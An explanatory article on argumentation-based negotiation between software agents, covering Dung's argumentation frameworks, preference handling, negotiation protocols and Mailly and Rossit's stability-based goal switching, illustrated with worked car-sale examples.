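# Argumentation-based negotiation between AI agents: preferences, opponent models and outcomes

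## Offers, arguments and when an argument is accepted

In automated negotiation, computer programs bargain with one another, usually on behalf of people or firms, over a price, a delivery date, a share of a resource or several terms at once. These programs are called agents because they pursue their owners' goals without step-by-step instructions. In argumentation-based negotiation, agents exchange reasons as well as offers. An agent can explain why it wants a deal, challenge the reasons behind the other side's position, or share a fact the other side lacked, and the other side may then value the same offer differently.

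In *Argumentation-based negotiation*, a survey of the early work, Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2004) define negotiation as interaction between agents who have conflicting interests but want to cooperate, and who look for a mutually acceptable way to divide scarce resources. These resources include time and services as well as goods and money.

### Bargaining with bids alone

Much of the field, as Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020) observed in *The current state of automated negotiation theory*, concentrates on agents that exchange offers and nothing else. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, describe the usual set-up. Two agents take turns: one proposes an offer, the other accepts it or answers with a counter-offer, and so on until somebody accepts or time runs out. An offer fixes a value for every issue at stake.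 When a car is for sale, the issues might be its price and its colour. Each agent has private preferences over the possible offers, which designers commonly write as a utility function, a rule that gives every offer a score:

u(ω) = w₁·e₁(ω₁) + … + wₙ·eₙ(ωₙ)

Here ω is the offer, ωᵢ is its value for issue i, eᵢ is the function that scores that value, and wᵢ is the weight of the issue, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose a buyer puts a weight of 0.8 on price and 0.2 on colour. A car that scores 0.5 on price and 1 on colour then scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 overall. The buyer also has a reservation value, the lowest score at which the buyer prefers a deal to no deal. If that is 0.55, the car is worth buying. Agents of this kind can exchange thousands of bids in less than a minute.

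Game theorists look for the best strategy in an exchange of offers, typically assuming that agents have unlimited computing power and know every possible outcome. Other designers use rules of thumb and test them in simulation. Rahwan and colleagues object that in both approaches an agent usually starts with preferences that are complete, correct and fixed. Their example is a buyer who pays extra for a brand of car in the belief that it is safer. If the belief is false, the buyer's preferences do not match what the buyer would actually gain. No sequence of prices will reveal the mistake, so someone has to give the buyer information such as crash statistics.

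Giving reasons also saves effort. In another of the survey's examples, a union rejects a pension plan and the management's agent offers a different pension plan, although the union wanted shorter hours. If the union's agent had said so, management could have addressed the workload immediately. An employee who is refused a large raise may get it after listing the year's achievements, or the manager may add working hours to the negotiation. Rahwan and colleagues also count threats and promises as arguments, although these work by changing what each side stands to gain or lose and need not correct anyone's beliefs.

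An agent that exchanges arguments has to do more than score incoming bids with its utility function. When a message contains a claim about the world, the agent has to decide whether to believe it and then work out how it affects the current offers. It also has to construct its own arguments and choose which one to send.

### From labour disputes to a general theory

Amgoud, Dimopoulos and Moraitis (2007), in *A Unified and General Framework for Argumentation-based Negotiation*, credit Katia Sycara with bringing argumentation into automated negotiation in the early 1990s, though Sycara's first papers on the idea date from 1985. Sycara's program PERSUADER mediated disputes between unions and management. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's page on *PERSUADER*, it combined reasoning from past cases with utility scores over several issues. Two influential papers followed in 1998.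 Sarit Kraus, Sycara and Amir Evenchik built a logical model that covered threats and rewards, and Parsons, Sierra and Jennings, in *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, gave agents a formal way to build arguments and attack each other's. Rahwan and colleagues then surveyed the separate systems together. Amgoud and colleagues objected that the early systems left it unclear when an agent should argue and what the receiver should do with an argument, and they proposed a framework based on Dung's theory of acceptance.

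An example in Parsons and colleagues' paper shows how giving reasons can reveal what is blocking a deal, which bids alone would not. One agent wants to hang a picture but has no nail, so it asks a second agent for one and explains its reasoning. The second agent refuses, explaining that it needs the nail to hang a mirror. The first agent then offers its screw and screwdriver, with a plan for hanging the mirror with them. The second agent finds no argument against the plan, adds it to its beliefs and gives up the nail.

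Parsons and colleagues suggested that explanations of this sort make agreement more likely and faster, but they offered the example only as an illustration. It also assumes that agents accept any proposal they cannot argue against. Rahwan and colleagues thought this rule reasonable for cooperative agents but doubtful for self-interested ones, which may well refuse to give anything up without getting something in return.

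### Reasons for choosing and reasons for believing

A buyer's agent and a dealer's agent might discuss two cars, one petrol and one electric. "Buy the electric car, because it costs less to run" is a practical argument, a reason for choosing an offer. It combines a belief (the car is cheap to run) with a goal (to spend little on running it). "The running-cost figures are out of date" is an epistemic argument, a reason for believing something. It is not a reason for choosing either car, but if it holds, it removes the belief that the practical argument relies on.

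Amgoud and colleagues build this difference into the rules about which arguments may attack which. An epistemic argument may attack either kind, but a practical argument may never attack an epistemic one, because that would be wishful thinking. For example, a buyer's desire for a cheap electric car is no evidence that electricity is cheap. Practical arguments for different offers attack each other because the offers are mutually exclusive, as the buyer will sign for only one car.

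The same divide affects how agents ought to judge arguments. Rahwan and colleagues point out that an agent's judgement of whether it is sunny should not depend on who wants it to be, whereas the choice of a deal should depend on what each party wants. Beliefs can still be hard to change. In their example, an airline has a better safety record than its rivals, but its marketing staff have to deal with travellers who think it is unsafe and will not fly with it until that impression changes.

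### Dung's definitions

Once several arguments are on the table, with some attacking others, the agents need a rule for deciding which ones stand. Nearly all the formal work takes its rule from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Phan Minh Dung's move was to ignore what the arguments say. An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and *attacks* is a list of which argument attacks which. One can draw it as a graph, with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack. Everything else follows from the arrows. For a set S of arguments:

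- S is **conflict-free** if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S **defends** an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B. An argument may defend itself by striking back.
- S is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a **stable extension** if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it.
- The **grounded extension** is the set one reaches by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding whatever those defend, then whatever the enlarged set defends, and stopping when nothing new comes in.

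"Extension" is the general word for a set of arguments that an agent can accept together under some rule. Dung's paper defines other kinds, such as the preferred extension, which is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set.

Dung's first example is a dispute about who is blocking peace talks. The first speaker says that talks are impossible because the other government does not recognise the speaker's own. The second replies that the non-recognition is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, so neither side has won. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. This third argument attacks the reply, and nothing attacks it, so it belongs to the grounded extension. It also defends the first argument by attacking its only attacker, so the first argument is included and the reply is not.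 Dung meant the theory to give an exact account of the old saying about having the last word.

Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, although it may be empty. A framework can have several stable extensions or none. It has none, for example, when its only argument attacks itself, or when it consists of three arguments that attack one another in a circle. Some logicians took the absence of a stable extension as a sign that a knowledge base contained an error. Dung disagreed, and gave examples of meaningful problems that have no stable extension.

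When there are several extensions, an agent needs a further rule for accepting arguments. An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one extension, and skeptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. (This is the later usage. Dung called the preferred extensions the credulous semantics and the grounded extension the skeptical one.) If no stable extension exists, every argument trivially belongs to all of them, so a program must check that one exists before reporting any argument as skeptically accepted. Amgoud and colleagues class an argument as accepted if it is in every extension, rejected if it is in none, and undecided if it is in some but not others.

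### One sale worked by hand

Suppose the buyer's agent leans towards the petrol car and the dealer's agent is pushing the electric one. Four arguments are in play.

| Argument | Content | Kind | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buy the petrol car, because it fits the budget | practical | B |
| B | Buy the electric car, because it costs less to run | practical | A |
| C | The running-cost figures are wrong, because they assume an old electricity tariff | epistemic | B, D |
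| D | The running-cost figures are right, because an independent tester updated them this year | epistemic | C |

A and B attack each other because they support different cars, and C and D do so because they contradict each other. C also attacks B, since B depends on the figures. In their retrospective on Dung's paper, Baroni, Toni and Verheij (2020) find the same pattern of attacks in debates about vegetarian diets, vaccination and which of two drugs to give a patient.

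Four arguments can form 16 sets, counting the empty one, and eight of these contain an attack. The other eight are the empty set, the four single arguments, and the pairs {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}. To be stable, a set must also attack every argument outside it. Only the three pairs do. In {A, C}, for instance, A attacks B and C attacks D, whereas C alone attacks B and D but not A. Each of the three stable extensions is a coherent way for the discussion to end. Either the petrol car is chosen with the figures in doubt, or it is chosen on budget with the figures sound, or the electric car is chosen with the figures sound.

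Each of the four arguments appears in some stable extension but none appears in all three, so all four are credulously accepted and none is skeptically accepted. The grounded extension is empty because every argument is attacked. An agent that accepted only the arguments in the grounded extension would commit to neither car. A is easier to defend than B, however. A's only attacker is B, and A attacks B in return. C also attacks B, but B does not attack C, so B appears only in extensions that also contain D, which attacks C. To sell the electric car, the dealer's agent therefore has to win the argument about the figures.

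The buyer's agent now produces a fifth argument, E, that the tester's update covered a different model. E attacks D, and nothing attacks E, so the grounded extension starts with {E}. E defends C by attacking D, C's only attacker, so the set grows to {C, E}. C defends A by attacking B, A's only attacker, so the set grows to {A, C, E}. No more arguments can be added, and this set is now also the only stable extension.

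| Argument | Stable extensions before E | Status before E | Status after E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | {A, C}, {A, D} | credulously accepted only | skeptically accepted |
| B | {B, D} | credulously accepted only | rejected |
| C | {A, C} | credulously accepted only | skeptically accepted |
| D | {A, D}, {B, D} | credulously accepted only | rejected |
| E | not yet raised | none | skeptically accepted |

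E settles the choice even though it is not about which car to buy, but only as long as the dealer's agent has no reply to it. A result is stable if no further reply could overturn it. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) applies this idea to Dung's frameworks, where it is different from the concept of a stable extension.

Dung's definitions treat every attack as successful. Amgoud and colleagues add a ranking of arguments, so that an attack fails when the agent prefers the argument under attack. In two of their small examples, arguing helps when it gives an agent new information, but not when the agents simply rank the same arguments differently. In the first, two agents know the same two arguments, one for each of two offers, and rank them in opposite orders. Exchanging the arguments changes nothing because neither agent learns anything, and the negotiation fails.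 In the second, both agents rank the argument for the first offer above the argument for the second, but one of them also knows a third argument that defeats the first. It sends that argument to the other agent, which ranks it above the first, drops its original choice and proposes the second offer, and they reach a deal.

Amgoud and colleagues also prove that a dialogue under their protocol always ends, and that it finds an offer acceptable to both agents if one exists at some step. The proofs assume that both agents start with the same list of offers and can recognise and rank any argument they receive. These are strong assumptions for two programs written by different firms.

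### Knowing the other side

An agent benefits from knowing beforehand which of its arguments will work. An opponent model is what the agent believes about the other side, either as a single best guess or as several possibilities, each with a probability. It may cover the opponent's preferences over offers, its beliefs about the world, the arguments available to it, or its strategy (how it bids and argues, and what it will accept).

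Baarslag and colleagues note that sharing private information can benefit both sides but also exposes a negotiator to exploitation, so agents that exchange only bids try to infer their opponent's private information from those bids. A common method is Bayesian learning, in which the agent starts with several hypotheses about its opponent and updates their probabilities after each offer. Suppose a dealer's agent thinks it equally likely that the buyer cares mostly about price or mostly about colour. The buyer then asks for a cheaper car in a worse colour. The dealer's agent would expect this bid 80% of the time from the first kind of buyer and 20% of the time from the second, so by Bayes' rule the probability that price matters most rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The method needs far more computation when there are many issues, because the number of possible preference profiles grows exponentially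 with the number of issues.

Better opponent models can lead to better and earlier agreements, and some designers use them to raise the joint score of both parties. An agent can learn more about its opponent from reasons than from bids. If the opponent refuses without giving a reason, the agent learns only that something was wrong with the offer. Van Veenen and Prakken, in *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*, study agents that state why they refused. The other side can then take the objection into account in its next offer, or dispute the objection if it rests on a mistake.

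## Defending a preferred offer when only one can win

Suppose the dealer in the earlier example also has a hybrid for sale. The two agents now have three offers, o1 (the petrol car), o2 (the hybrid) and o3 (the electric car), and one practical argument for each (p1, p2 and p3). The buyer will purchase at most one car, so each argument attacks the other two, and an agent can accept only one of them at a time.

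### What the attacks settle by themselves

If the only arguments are p1, p2 and p3, one for each offer, each attacks the other two. Under Dung's definitions, the only conflict-free sets are then the empty set, {p1}, {p2} and {p3}. Each of the three single-argument sets is a stable extension because its argument attacks both of the others. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker. All three arguments are therefore credulously accepted and none is skeptically accepted. Similarly, ten offers would give ten stable extensions. The attacks show only that the offers exclude one another, which both agents knew before they started.

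Epistemic arguments can narrow the choice. If someone shows that the petrol car, p1, has failed its emissions test, and nobody can answer, that eliminates p1 and leaves two stable extensions, one with p2 and one with p3. An agent that wants only p3 to remain needs an objection to every rival, and so one more for each car added, while a single unanswered objection is still enough to eliminate p3.

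Several arguments may also support the same offer. Amgoud and colleagues make these attack each other too, so only the strongest counts. *A formal analysis of the role of argumentation in negotiation dialogues* (Amgoud and Vesic, 2011) allows arguments for the same offer to be accepted together, so an extension may contain every argument for the hybrid but none for another car.

### Where the preferences go

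The agents need their preferences to choose between the three extensions. Mailly and Rossit keep these preferences outside the graph. Each agent ranks the offers, perhaps by a utility score, and tries to get the argument for its top offer accepted by the end of the debate. If the buyer ranks o1 above o2 above o3 and the dealer has the opposite order, the buyer's agent defends p1 and the dealer's agent defends p3 in a single shared graph.

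The rankings do not change which sets are extensions, so whether the agents have reached their goals depends on what "accepted" means. If an offer is accepted when it belongs to at least one stable extension (credulous acceptance), both agents have reached their goals before either makes a move, because p1 and p3 each belong to one. If an offer must belong to every stable extension (skeptical acceptance), neither agent has reached its goal, and they can make progress only by adding arguments that get the rival offers rejected.

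The alternative is to put the preferences into the graph, as Amgoud and colleagues do with their ranking of arguments. They call an attack that succeeds a defeat:

a defeats b if a attacks b and not (b ⪰ a)

Here b ⪰ a means that the agent ranks b at least as high as a. Each car has only one argument, so the buyer's agent can rank the arguments as the buyer ranks the cars, and the dealer's agent can do the same for the dealer. Each agent then has a graph of its own, with three of the six attacks gone:

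| Agent | Ranking | Attacks that succeed | Stable extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's | p1, p2, p3 | p1 on p2, p1 on p3, p2 on p3 | {p1} |
| Dealer's | p3, p2, p1 | p3 on p2, p3 on p1, p2 on p1 | {p3} |

Each agent's favourite is now skeptically accepted in its own graph, and it is also the grounded extension. Amgoud and Vesic give the general condition. When no epistemic argument attacks a practical one, an offer wins outright exactly when one of its arguments ranks strictly above every argument for every other offer. (Amgoud and colleagues' paper includes a theorem that an agent with only practical arguments and no ties in its ranking never has an acceptable offer. Both agents in the table are counterexamples, and so is one of the paper's own examples. The theorem is true only when no argument outranks all the others.)

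This method loses information. The buyer prefers the hybrid to the electric car, but the buyer's agent now rejects both p2 and p3 and treats them alike. Amgoud and colleagues sort offers into four classes, from best to worst:

- acceptable: at least one argument for the offer is accepted
- negotiable: every argument for it is undecided
- non-supported: it has no arguments
- rejected: every argument for it is rejected

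If the dealer also had a diesel van that nobody had argued for, both agents would rank the van above the hybrid, their second choice. *Extending Argumentation to make good Decisions* makes the related criticism that Dung's rules can give counterintuitive decisions because they don't take proper account of preferences. It proposes a new kind of extension, the super-stable extension, to fix this.

Ties also cause a problem. If the buyer likes the petrol car and the hybrid equally, neither attack between p1 and p2 succeeds under the rule above, so {p1, p2} becomes an extension even though the buyer will purchase only one car. Amgoud and colleagues' agent then picks one of the two at random. Amgoud and Vesic cancel an attack only if the agent strictly prefers its target to the attacker, so p1 and p2 still attack each other and there are two stable extensions.

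When a one-way attack, such as an epistemic argument against a practical one, targets a preferred argument, the most common choice is to delete the attack, according to *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation Under a Claim-Centric View* (2022). Suppose a buyer likes the electric car so much that p3 outranks the objection that its running-cost figures are wrong. Deleting the attack leaves both arguments standing, so the buyer chooses the car for its low running costs while accepting that the figures behind them are wrong. *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (2024) describes this as a known flaw, since the resulting extensions need not be conflict-free.

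Some designers reverse the attack instead of deleting it, which would turn the buyer's fondness into evidence against the objection. Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, in *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, propose keeping the attack and ignoring the preference. Amgoud and Vesic avoid the problem by ranking every epistemic argument above every practical one. For mutually exclusive arguments, deleting and reversing have the same result, because either way only the stronger argument's attack on the weaker remains.

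*Adaptive Agent Negotiation via Argumentation* (Kakas and Moraitis, 2006) makes rankings depend on roles and circumstances, through rules that can themselves conflict. In its example, a seller normally prefers a high price to a low one, but during a sale it prefers the low price for a regular customer who buys two items or accepts late delivery.

### Arguing without any knowledge of the opponent

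Mailly and Rossit's basic protocol keeps preferences outside the graph and assumes that the agents know nothing about each other. Each agent's goal is the argument for its favourite offer. The agents take turns, and on each turn an agent may add one or more arguments that defend its goal. Mailly and Rossit do not specify when to stop, but the simplest rule is to end the debate when neither agent has anything useful to add.

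Here is a short run with the three cars.

| Turn | Argument added | Stable extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | {p1}, {p2}, {p3} |
| Dealer's agent | d1: petrol cars may not enter the city centre (attacks p1) | {d1, p2}, {d1, p3} |
| Buyer's agent | b1: the ban covers only older petrol cars (attacks d1) | {b1, p1}, {b1, p2}, {b1, p3} |
| Dealer's agent | none | unchanged |
| Buyer's agent | b2: the buyer has nowhere to charge a car (attacks p3) | {b1, b2, p1}, {b1, b2, p2} |

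The buyer's agent needs b1 just to get back to the starting position. It uses b2 to eliminate the dealer's favourite, but it still has not won, because it has no argument against the hybrid. The debate ends with two cars left, the petrol car the buyer prefers and the hybrid the dealer prefers, and the protocol has no rule for choosing between them.

An agent that cannot anticipate any replies also has no way to tell whether its favourite offer can still be defended successfully, so it keeps defending it. Mailly and Rossit illustrate the consequences with a debate over three offers and six further arguments, which the next section works through.

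### Protocols in which agents concede

Amgoud and colleagues' protocol, by contrast, includes a rule for giving up. One agent opens with its best offer and no argument, since the other side has not yet disagreed. The agents then take turns. Each may propose an offer, with or without a supporting argument, or send an argument that defeats one of its opponent's arguments. An agent must choose its proposals from the best class of offers it has left, may never propose an offer it rejects, and may not repeat a move. The negotiation succeeds as soon as both agents have proposed the same offer.

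An agent can defend an offer as long as it has an unused argument that supports the offer or defeats something its opponent has put forward. When it runs out of such arguments, it has to propose a different offer. If that offer comes from a lower class, the agent has conceded. Concessions here depend on the status of the arguments, whereas agents that bargain by numerical utility can lower their demands gradually.

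*Argumentative Alternating Offers* (Hadidi, Dimopoulos and Moraitis, 2010) combines arguments with the exchange of offers and counter-offers. Agents drop rejected offers and concede when they can no longer defend their best ones. Amgoud and Vesic describe the protocol as a slightly different version of the 2007 one. The main change from the basic protocol is that an agent that loses an argument moves on to another offer.

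Preferences do not always lead an agent to a sensible offer. In the three-car example, with preferences inside the graph and no epistemic arguments, the buyer's agent accepts o1 and rejects the other two offers, while the dealer's agent accepts o3 and rejects the other two. Neither may propose the hybrid, so the negotiation fails even though the hybrid is the obvious compromise. If the agents had no rankings, every offer would be negotiable, and they would settle on the first car they both proposed.

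In Kakas and Moraitis's approach, each agent instead insists on its own goal as long as it can find new conditions to support it. The first agent to run out starts a conciliation phase, looking for conditions under which it could accept the other's offer. In their example, a seller asks for a high price on normal payment terms. The buyer objects that the price is too high and proposes a low one. The seller then offers the high price with payment by instalments, but the buyer rejects this and offers to pay the low price in cash.

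The seller has no further support for a high price, so it looks for conditions that would justify a low one. It first proposes that the buyer be a regular customer and take two items. The buyer is a regular customer but wants only one item. The seller then suggests late delivery in exchange for the low price, and the buyer agrees. Delivery was not under negotiation at the start. Kakas and Moraitis prove that the exchange always ends if both agents have finitely many rules, and that any deal follows skeptically from each agent's own rules together with the conditions they have agreed on.

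### When exchanging arguments changes the outcome

Amgoud and Vesic illustrate the benefit of arguing with an example in which two professors have to hire one research assistant. The first prefers Carla, then John, then Mary, and the second prefers John, then Carla, then Mary. If the professors can only propose names, one of them gives way, or they settle on Mary, whom both like least, or they hire nobody. But if the first professor mentions that Carla has recently done very interesting work on the second professor's topic, the second comes to prefer Carla too, and neither has to concede.

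They prove that an agent's preferences over offers never change in a dialogue without arguments. So if no offer is acceptable to both agents at the start, exchanging offers will not produce one, and only a concession can lead to a deal. Arguments can change preferences, but the effect depends on the kind of argument. A new practical argument can improve the status of the offer it supports and worsen the status of the others, but it never affects which beliefs the agent accepts. A new epistemic argument can help an offer by removing the support for its rival.

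Exchanging arguments changes nothing if each agent already knows every argument the other could contribute, as in the first of Amgoud and colleagues' two examples in the previous section. Amgoud and Vesic also identify a case in which persuasion is always possible. Suppose the agents rank a group of arguments in the same way, no argument outside the group attacks any argument in it, and one agent knows every argument in the group that the other knows. If that agent skeptically accepts an argument in the group that supports an offer, there is a dialogue that persuades the other agent to accept the offer.

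To judge whether arguing improves the result, Amgoud and Vesic need a standard that does not depend on how the dialogue happens to go. They call an offer an ideal solution if both agents would accept it once each knew all the arguments of both, with each agent still using its own ranking. They then compare what the agents can achieve with and without arguments:

| Do both accept some offer at the start? | Is there an ideal solution? | Exchanging offers only | Exchanging arguments as well |
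|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | A deal requires a concession and may miss the ideal offer | The agents can reach the ideal offer |
| Yes | Yes | The agents can agree at once, perhaps on an offer that is not ideal | The agents can move to the ideal offer |
| Yes | No | The agents can agree at once, but at least one would refuse if fully informed | The agents concede or fail to agree |
| No | No | A concession may land on the offer that both would rank last if fully informed | Any concession is better informed |

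Amgoud and Vesic conclude that arguing can improve the quality of the outcome and never decreases it. In the third row, however, arguing can destroy a deal that the agents would otherwise have made. Amgoud and Vesic do not count this as a loss because they think an agent does better to walk away than to accept something it would refuse if it knew more. They give the example of a buyer who prefers a house for its second bathroom until learning how much energy it uses. Their view is reasonable for the buyer, but the seller still loses a sale.

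The conclusion also depends on how much the agents disclose. Amgoud and Vesic prove that some dialogue leads to the ideal solution, in the extreme case one in which the agents exchange every argument they do not share. They present their results as holding under any protocol and any strategy, but they do not prove that every dialogue improves the outcome. Suppose the hybrid has been sold, leaving only the petrol car and the electric car. The dealer's agent knows that the manufacturer recalled the petrol car and has since fixed the fault, but it tells the buyer's agent only about the recall. The buyer's agent then rejects the petrol car and accepts the electric one, which it would have refused had it known about the repair. If the two agents had exchanged only offers, they would have failed to agree, which by Amgoud and Vesic's own standard is a better outcome for the buyer than accepting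 the electric car. Their definition of a dialogue allows an agent to send an argument that it knows how to refute.

Amgoud and colleagues' guarantees for their own protocol are also weaker than they may sound. If the agents reach a deal, there was some step at which neither rejected it, but this need not be the last step. If they fail, at least one of them rejected each offer at every step. As the hybrid showed, though, an agent may reject an offer simply because it prefers another.

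Both analyses assume that the agents share a list of offers, use only arguments in favour of offers, and never change how they rank arguments. An agent can therefore teach its opponent a new fact, but it cannot persuade the opponent that running costs should matter more than the purchase price. Kakas and Moraitis's conditional rankings partly allow such persuasion, since a change in circumstances can change the ranking.

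### Why this is not a search for the truth

Researchers also use argumentation frameworks for inquiry, in which the participants want to establish a fact. Mailly and Rossit took the idea of stability from work by Testerink, Odekerken and Bex on investigating internet trade fraud. In that system a claim such as "this was fraud" can be defended, out, blocked, or without any argument in its favour. "Blocked" means that the arguments on each side keep each other from being accepted. That is a good answer for an investigator, who should not reach a verdict the evidence does not support. The system uses the grounded extension, which leaves out anything still in dispute, so applying it to the three cars would mean selling none of them.

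Negotiators can reasonably pick one of several stable extensions because they are choosing what to do, and more than one choice may be defensible. Two negotiators may also disagree without either being mistaken. Amgoud and Vesic note that agents with the same arguments can have different best offers, because each ranks the arguments in its own way. In an inquiry, such a disagreement would mean that the evidence had not settled the question.

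Agents in a negotiation choose which facts to mention. An investigator who knew about both the recall and the repair would report both. The dealer's agent has a reason to mention only the recall, so if the buyer's agent stops defending the petrol car, that is weak evidence that anything is wrong with it.

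## When a preferred offer can no longer win

In the basic protocol, an agent cannot tell when its favourite offer can no longer win. Mailly and Rossit have the agent start with a list of everything that might still come up in the debate and check whether any continuation could make that offer win. If none could, the agent drops it and defends its second choice.

### The universe and its futures

The list is called the argumentation universe. It is a framework like Dung's, with a finite set of arguments and the attacks between them, and it contains every argument that the agent thinks could enter the debate. The arguments that the agents have put forward so far form a smaller framework inside it. An attack takes effect once the agents have put forward both of the arguments involved, so each new argument brings in every attack the universe lists between it and the arguments already there.

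A future framework contains every argument stated so far and possibly more from the universe, since agents may add arguments but not withdraw them. The present framework is one of its own futures, because the agents might add nothing more. With k arguments still unstated there are 2^k futures, so three unstated arguments give eight futures and twenty give more than a million.

Mailly and Rossit define stability for one argument at a time. Given some rule for acceptance, the present framework is stable with respect to an argument if one of two conditions holds:

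- the argument is accepted in every future framework, or
- the argument is accepted in no future framework.

Stability therefore describes what may happen to an argument over time, whereas a stable extension is a set of arguments in a single framework. One can check stability using stable extensions, but also using grounded, preferred or complete ones. (A complete extension is an admissible set that contains everything it defends.)

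The idea of stability comes from the fraud program of Testerink, Odekerken and Bex (2019), which gathers facts by asking questions. The program has a set of rules, the answers it has received so far, the questions it may still ask, and one conclusion of interest, such as "this was fraud". The conclusion is stable if no combination of further answers could change its status, and the program can then stop asking. Their algorithm is fast because it only approximates this check. Every conclusion it reports as stable is stable, but it misses some stable conclusions, so the program sometimes asks unnecessary questions.

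Since September 2019, Dutch police have used a system of this kind to take in reports of online trade fraud, and it has hundreds of users a day, according to Odekerken, Borg and Bex (2024) in *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks*. The Dutch government's algorithm register describes a related tool, built by the police and Utrecht University, that can explain why it does not need to ask another question.

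Mailly and Rossit removed the rules and facts and kept only arguments and attacks, so that their definition works with any kind of extension. They also replaced the approximation with an exact test. In a negotiation, new arguments come from an opponent with its own interests rather than a witness answering questions. The definition covers both cases because it considers every possible addition, no matter who makes it or why, so the agent does not have to predict the opponent's strategy.

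Their rule for negotiators is that an agent should make a goal switch when the argument for its preferred offer is rejected and stable, because nothing anyone could say will then get that offer accepted. In a goal switch, the agent defends the argument for its next best offer instead. It can repeat the test down its ranking until it finds an offer that could still be accepted. The agent never has to return to an offer it has given up, because every future of a later framework is also a future of the earlier one. An agent with ten offers therefore switches at most nine times, if its universe does not change.

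### Three cars and eight futures

Mailly and Rossit illustrate the rule with three offers and six further arguments, which they leave abstract. Their first agent ranks o3 above o2 above o1, and their second agent has the opposite order. These are the rankings of the dealer's agent and the buyer's agent in the earlier example, with o1 the petrol car, o2 the hybrid and o3 the electric car. One way to fill in the six arguments is this:

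| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | The petrol car would cost the buyer too much in fuel | p1 |
| a2 | The petrol car's exhaust filter clogs unless the car makes regular long trips | p1 |
| a3 | The city charges cars by their emissions, and the petrol car emits the most | p1 |
| a4 | The city charges by weight, not emissions, and the hybrid is the heaviest of the three | a3, p2 |
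| a5 | The buyer drives long distances | a2, a6 |
| a6 | The buyer drives very little | a1, a5 |

As before, p1, p2 and p3 are the practical arguments for the three cars, and each attacks the other two. The dealer's agent opens by presenting a1, a2 and a3 together. No argument presented so far attacks these three, so they belong to every extension and p1 belongs to none. There are two stable extensions, {a1, a2, a3, p2} and {a1, a2, a3, p3}, so the hybrid and the electric car both remain possible.

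The buyer's agent has one argument available, a4, and using it leads to the electric car (p3), the offer the agent likes least. If the agent cannot look ahead, a4 seems an excellent move, because it defeats one of the three objections to the petrol car (p1) and also a rival offer, the hybrid (p2). But a1 and a2 still stand, so p1 is still rejected. With p2 also defeated, p3 has no surviving attacker, and the only stable extension is {a1, a2, a4, p3}.

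Suppose instead that the buyer's agent knows the whole universe. Three arguments are still unspoken, a4, a5 and a6, and each may or may not come up:

| Arguments added | Stable extensions | Offers in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| none | {a1, a2, a3, p2}, {a1, a2, a3, p3} | o2, o3 |
| a5 | {a1, a3, a5, p2}, {a1, a3, a5, p3} | o2, o3 |
| a6 | {a2, a3, a6, p2}, {a2, a3, a6, p3} | o2, o3 |
| a5, a6 | {a1, a3, a5} or {a2, a3, a6}, each with p2 or with p3 | o2, o3 |
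| a4 | {a1, a2, a4, p3} | o3 |
| a4, a5 | {a1, a4, a5, p3} | o3 |
| a4, a6 | {a2, a4, a6, p3} | o3 |
| a4, a5, a6 | {a1, a4, a5, p3}, {a2, a4, a6, p3} | o3 |

The petrol car (p1) does not win in any future. Each of the three objections needs its own reply, with a4 answering a3, a5 answering a2 and a6 answering a1. Only the last future contains all three replies, but a5 and a6 contradict each other because the buyer can't both drive a lot, which answers the complaint about the filter, and drive very little, which answers the complaint about fuel. So p1 is rejected and stable, and the buyer's agent should switch to p2.

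The hybrid belongs to at least one stable extension in the four futures without a4, and the electric car does so in all eight. After the switch, the buyer's agent has reason to withhold a4, because putting it forward would leave the electric car as the only offer. If the agent proposes the hybrid and nobody adds another argument, the debate ends with the two cars tied. The switch also saves rounds of argument about a car that could not win. Mailly and Rossit count both as benefits, but they had not yet implemented the method or tested it in negotiations, and this example does not show whether switching helps in general.

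The tie lasts only until an agent states a4. If the dealer's agent also knew a4, it would have a good reason to use it, because a4 would remove the hybrid. The dealer's agent would lose its own objection a3, but it would still have two others against the petrol car.

### What the verdict depends on

Mailly and Rossit point out that p1 is stable in the example under both credulous and skeptical acceptance, but their rule does not specify which the agent should use. The choice matters for the next offer, the hybrid (p2). As the table shows, p2 is in some of the stable extensions in four futures but never in all of them, since at least one always contains p3 instead. Under skeptical acceptance p2 is therefore also rejected and stable, so the agent would abandon it too and end up defending the electric car, which the method was meant to prevent.

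The same thing happens whenever offers are mutually exclusive and the agent has no objection to its opponent's favourite. Belonging to every stable extension is a reasonable test of whether an offer has won, but a poor test of whether to give up on it. For that decision, the agent should use a credulous test and give up only when the offer can no longer belong to any extension. Grounded extensions are no better for this decision, since they leave out both p2 and p3 in the four futures without a4.

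Odekerken, Borg and Bex use a finer definition of stability. They divide unaccepted arguments into those that are out, because something in the extension attacks them, and those that are undecided. An argument is stable only if it has the same status (accepted, out or undecided) in every future. Under the grounded extension, the petrol car (p1) is out in seven of the eight futures. In the eighth, a5 and a6 block each other, the grounded extension shrinks to {a4}, and p1 is undecided. The petrol car is therefore stable by Mailly and Rossit's definition but not by the finer one. A fraud investigator would want to know whether a claim is refuted or merely unresolved, but a negotiator deciding whether to keep defending an offer needs to know only whether it can be accepted.

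Whether an offer can still win also depends on which arguments the universe contains. Suppose it includes an argument a7, that the manufacturer is offering free fuel for three years. This argument attacks a1 however much the buyer drives, and nothing attacks it. If a4, a5 and a7 all come up, they counter the three objections without contradicting one another, and {a4, a5, a7, p1} is a stable extension. The petrol car could then win, and an agent that did not know about a7 would have given up on the car too soon.

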